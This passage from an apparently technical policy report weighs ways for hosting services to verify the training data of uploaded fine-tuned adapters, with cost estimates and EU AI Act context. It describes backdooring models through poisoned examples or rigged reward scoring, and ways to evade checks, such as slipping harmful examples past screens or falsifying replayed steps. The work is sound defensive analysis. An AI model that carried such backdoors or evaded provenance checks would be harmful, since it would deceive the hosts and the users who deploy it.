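| Replayable transcript | Slightly slower training, and under $1 a month for storage | $1–7 for a full replay | Dataset, program and settings | Nobody, if the replay is full and exact | Get harmful examples past the screen; if the host replays only a sample, falsify a few steps |
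| Training in an approved attested cloud | About $1.10, if confidential mode costs no extra | Almost nothing per adapter, after a review of the training program | Hashes and the screen's verdict | Chip maker, cloud company and program reviewers | Exploit a bug in the approved program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | About $390, if a claimed speed is real | Under a second of computing | Commitments and the proven facts about the data | The cryptography and whoever wrote the equations | Rewrite harmful examples until they pass the screen, or exploit a missing equation |
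| Handing over the data for retraining | The host's fee | About $1 | Dataset, program and settings | Nobody | Get harmful examples past the screen |

The zero-knowledge price assumes that Akgül and colleagues' claimed 16 hours is accurate and that the server has eight GPUs. None of the systems described earlier has been convincingly shown to produce such a proof for a model of this size.

Storing the transcript costs little. If the customer saves a checkpoint every 25 steps, the 75 copies of the adapter take up 6.3 GB. AdamW also keeps two 32-bit running averages for each weight, which add about 25 GB. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing all of this costs about 63 cents a month. Uploading it at 100 megabits per second would take about 42 minutes, which is longer than the fastest replay, so the customer should keep the checkpoints and send them only if the host's result doesn't match.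 The dataset is only about 20 MB of text.

Labor is likely to be the largest expense. If the screen flags 60 of the 10,000 examples and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the review takes two hours and, at $40 an hour, costs $80, far more than the replay. A host that does the fine-tuning itself also pays for this review, so it is a cost of screening data rather than of proving provenance. The attested cloud also needs experts to review the training program. If that costs $20,000 and the program certifies 1,000 adapters, the expert review adds $20 to the cost of each.

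Whether customers would accept these costs depends on how they use their adapters. Fireworks AI runs uploaded adapters only on dedicated GPUs. At $3 an hour, one GPU costs $2,160 for 30 days, so a $7 replay would add 0.3% and a $390 proof would add 18%. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) roughly guess that the cost of verification hardware becomes a significant burden on AI developers at 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require the hardware, and 20% if it has high-level support. By that standard, most customers could easily afford a replay but not a zero-knowledge proof.

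A customer who uploads a new adapter every day would pay up to $7 for each replay on top of $72 for the GPU, or almost 10% more. Cloudflare lets each account test up to 100 adapters, and replaying all of them would cost $100 to $700. A host could avoid most of this cost by allowing private tests without proof and replaying only the version the customer wants to deploy.

### Models that already exist

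A new rule would immediately affect models whose developers never expected to have to prove what data they used. They may have lost the random seed, updated their software or deleted the data. If the dataset still exists, the owner of a small adapter can retrain it for about $1, but the result won't be identical to the old adapter, so the owner will have to test the new one. The owner of a large model may not be able to afford retraining.

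Customers also upload models that other people trained. Together AI can import an adapter directly from Hugging Face, but the customer may know nothing about the adapter's training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier study in which only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card. A strict rule would exclude most of these models unless their developers supplied the data.

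The EU faced a similar problem when it began requiring summaries of training data. It gave companies two extra years for models already on the market, and let them leave gaps in a summary if they explained why the information was missing. A host could likewise accept older adapters for a limited time and test them more thoroughly.

Customers might then pass off new adapters as old ones. To prevent this, on the day the rule takes effect, the host can hash every model it stores. For models stored elsewhere, it can accept a claimed date only if someone posted the model's hash to a public log before that day.

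### Merged, quantized and distilled models

A provenance proof covers one file, but developers often modify a model after training. Each modification produces a file with a new hash, so the proof does not cover the new file unless the customer records the modification too.

Merging combines several models into one. With two adapters for the same base model, the merged weights could be

W = W_base + c₁B₁A₁ + c₂B₂A₂

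where c₁ and c₂ determine how strongly each adapter counts. If both adapters have valid proofs, the host can repeat this short calculation and compare the result with the upload. If either adapter lacks a proof, the merged model does too.

The host also has to limit which merging recipes it accepts, because a customer who can choose a separate coefficient for every weight can turn two approved adapters into almost any third one. Accepting only recipes with a few coefficients can prevent this. The host should also test the merged model, because testing the adapters separately doesn't show how they behave together.

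The simplest way to handle quantization is for the customer to upload the 16-bit weights that the proof covers and for the host to round them. Fireworks already offers quantization as a deployment option. A customer who needs to upload a quantized file would have to record the method and the build environment, which Liu and Tsai found missing from all the popular repositories they examined. Some methods also use sample texts to decide how to round, and for those the record must include the texts.

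Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, is harder to record because a proof for the student doesn't cover the teacher's training. To cover that too, the customer would have to record the teacher's hash, the prompts and the generation settings, and supply a provenance proof for the teacher. Customers whose teacher is a commercial model they use through an online service can't do this because they never see its weights. The company that runs the model could sign its outputs, but the host would then have to trust that company.

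Some student models are trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token rather than on finished text. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the full probabilities for 5 million positions would take about 1.3 TB at 16 bits each. A text classifier can't screen these probabilities. The host could require the customer to train on the teacher's text, or accept only teachers it has already approved.

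### Data that the host can't screen in advance

Reinforcement learning generates its training examples during training, so the host has no finished dataset to screen beforehand. The host can instead review what produces the examples: the prompts, the program that scores the answers, and any other model that program uses. If the host can replay the training exactly, it can collect the examples during the replay and screen them before serving the model.

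This takes much more work than screening an ordinary dataset. Training that generates 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts in each of 10 rounds produces 160,000 answers. At the flag rate used above, a reviewer would have to read 960 of them, which would take 32 hours. The scoring program also needs careful review, because a single extra line could reward the model for obeying a secret phrase.

For data that the host isn't allowed to see, an attested cloud is the only one of the five options that uses demonstrated technology at a modest price. Other customers may let the host see their data but not keep a copy. If the host deletes the dataset after replaying the training, it can keep the hashes and search them for exact copies of newly discovered harmful examples, but it can't apply a better screen later or look for the cause of a problem. Keeping the data is also risky, because a collection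 of many companies' training data would attract thieves. A contract could set how long the host keeps each dataset.

### Honest customers who fail the check

Many honest customers would probably fail at first because their records are incomplete. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) examined 714 public machine-learning projects that use DVC. This tool lists the files each stage depends on so that it can skip stages whose inputs haven't changed. Of the 3,969 stages that run Python programs, 54% depended on at least one local code file missing from the list.

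Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also tried to rerun 40 stages in which such an omission seemed to have left an outdated result in use. Only three completed and gave the same result when run twice on the same version. Most of the others failed for reasons such as missing files, undeclared software packages and errors in the code. Four gave different results on identical runs. The tests had no internet access and a three-minute limit. Nobody had prepared the projects for inspection, so customers who knew the requirements in advance would do better.

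When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla used a program to find the code files that each stage imports, the share of project updates that relied on an outdated result fell from 3.3% to 0.4%. This suggests that a host should give customers a tool that records the training environment automatically, instead of asking them to fill in a form.

If few customers are dishonest, even a fairly reliable check would reject more honest customers than dishonest ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 uploads are dishonest, and the check catches them all but also fails 1% of honest uploads. About 100 of the 110 failed uploads would be honest, so the host can't treat a failure as proof of fraud. It could look for the cause in the checkpoints and, if it finds none, offer to serve the adapter produced by its own replay.

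### Who would be deterred

Llama's weights are public, so a malicious customer can run a harmful adapter without a host, on a rented GPU or their own computer. A customer who fails one host's check could also upload the adapter to a less strict host the same day, because Together AI, Fireworks and Cloudflare all accept adapters as the same two files, `adapter_config.json` and `adapter_model.safetensors`.

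A rule at one host is therefore most useful when the customer needs that host to reach other people. Fireworks lets customers publish models in its catalog, where anyone with an account can deploy them. Someone who wants strangers to use a backdoored model benefits from that catalog and could not replace it with a private GPU. A host could begin by requiring proof only for published models, which would cost less than checking every upload and drive away fewer customers.

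The rule could also protect customers from their own suppliers. Suppose a company pays a contractor to train an adapter, and the contractor adds 25 backdoor examples. The company uploads the adapter without knowing about them. If the host requires a replay, the company has to ask the contractor for the data and settings. The contractor then has to disclose the extra examples or supply a record that won't reproduce the adapter. The company would have a reason to ask for these records even if the host didn't require a replay, but few companies could check them on their own.

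If many hosts adopted the same rule, customers could prove each adapter's origin just once. The first host would replay the training and sign the result, and the others would accept its signature. Customers would save time and money, but a careless host could approve a bad adapter for all the others. The hosts would need to agree on minimum standards and stop accepting signatures from any host that didn't meet them.

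Even if every host had such a rule, people could still run their weights on rented GPUs. A cloud company that rents out a whole machine usually doesn't know which weights its customer is running, and confidential computing is designed to keep it from finding out. Petrie and Aarne suggest that cloud companies could help verify how customers use AI chips within one country. For international agreements, they propose adding a tamper-evident monitoring device to the chips. They estimate that new chips with the device built in would take about 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. Someone training a small adapter could keep using an old chip long after that.

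### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act already requires some disclosure of training data, but it exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must describe their data sources, including the large public datasets they used and the websites they collected the most data from, and how they removed illegal content. Companies don't have to prove that the weights came from the data they describe.

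According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, these duties extend to someone who modifies a model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Even for a model barely that large, a third of the training computation is about 70,000 times what the Llama adapter's run used. A company that crosses the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. These guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

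By January 12, 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five published summaries, none of them from a major provider. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine companies that fail to publish a summary up to €15 million or 3% of their annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

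A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus also took effect in the summer of 2026. It postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An article on the legal news site Mondaq says it did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

A law that required hosts to check uploaded weights would have to cover much smaller training runs than the AI Act does. Customers would find it harder to avoid the check by changing hosts, at least within the countries the law covered. The law could also impose fines for false declarations, but it would have to require hosts to verify customers' identities, because fines wouldn't deter anonymous customers.
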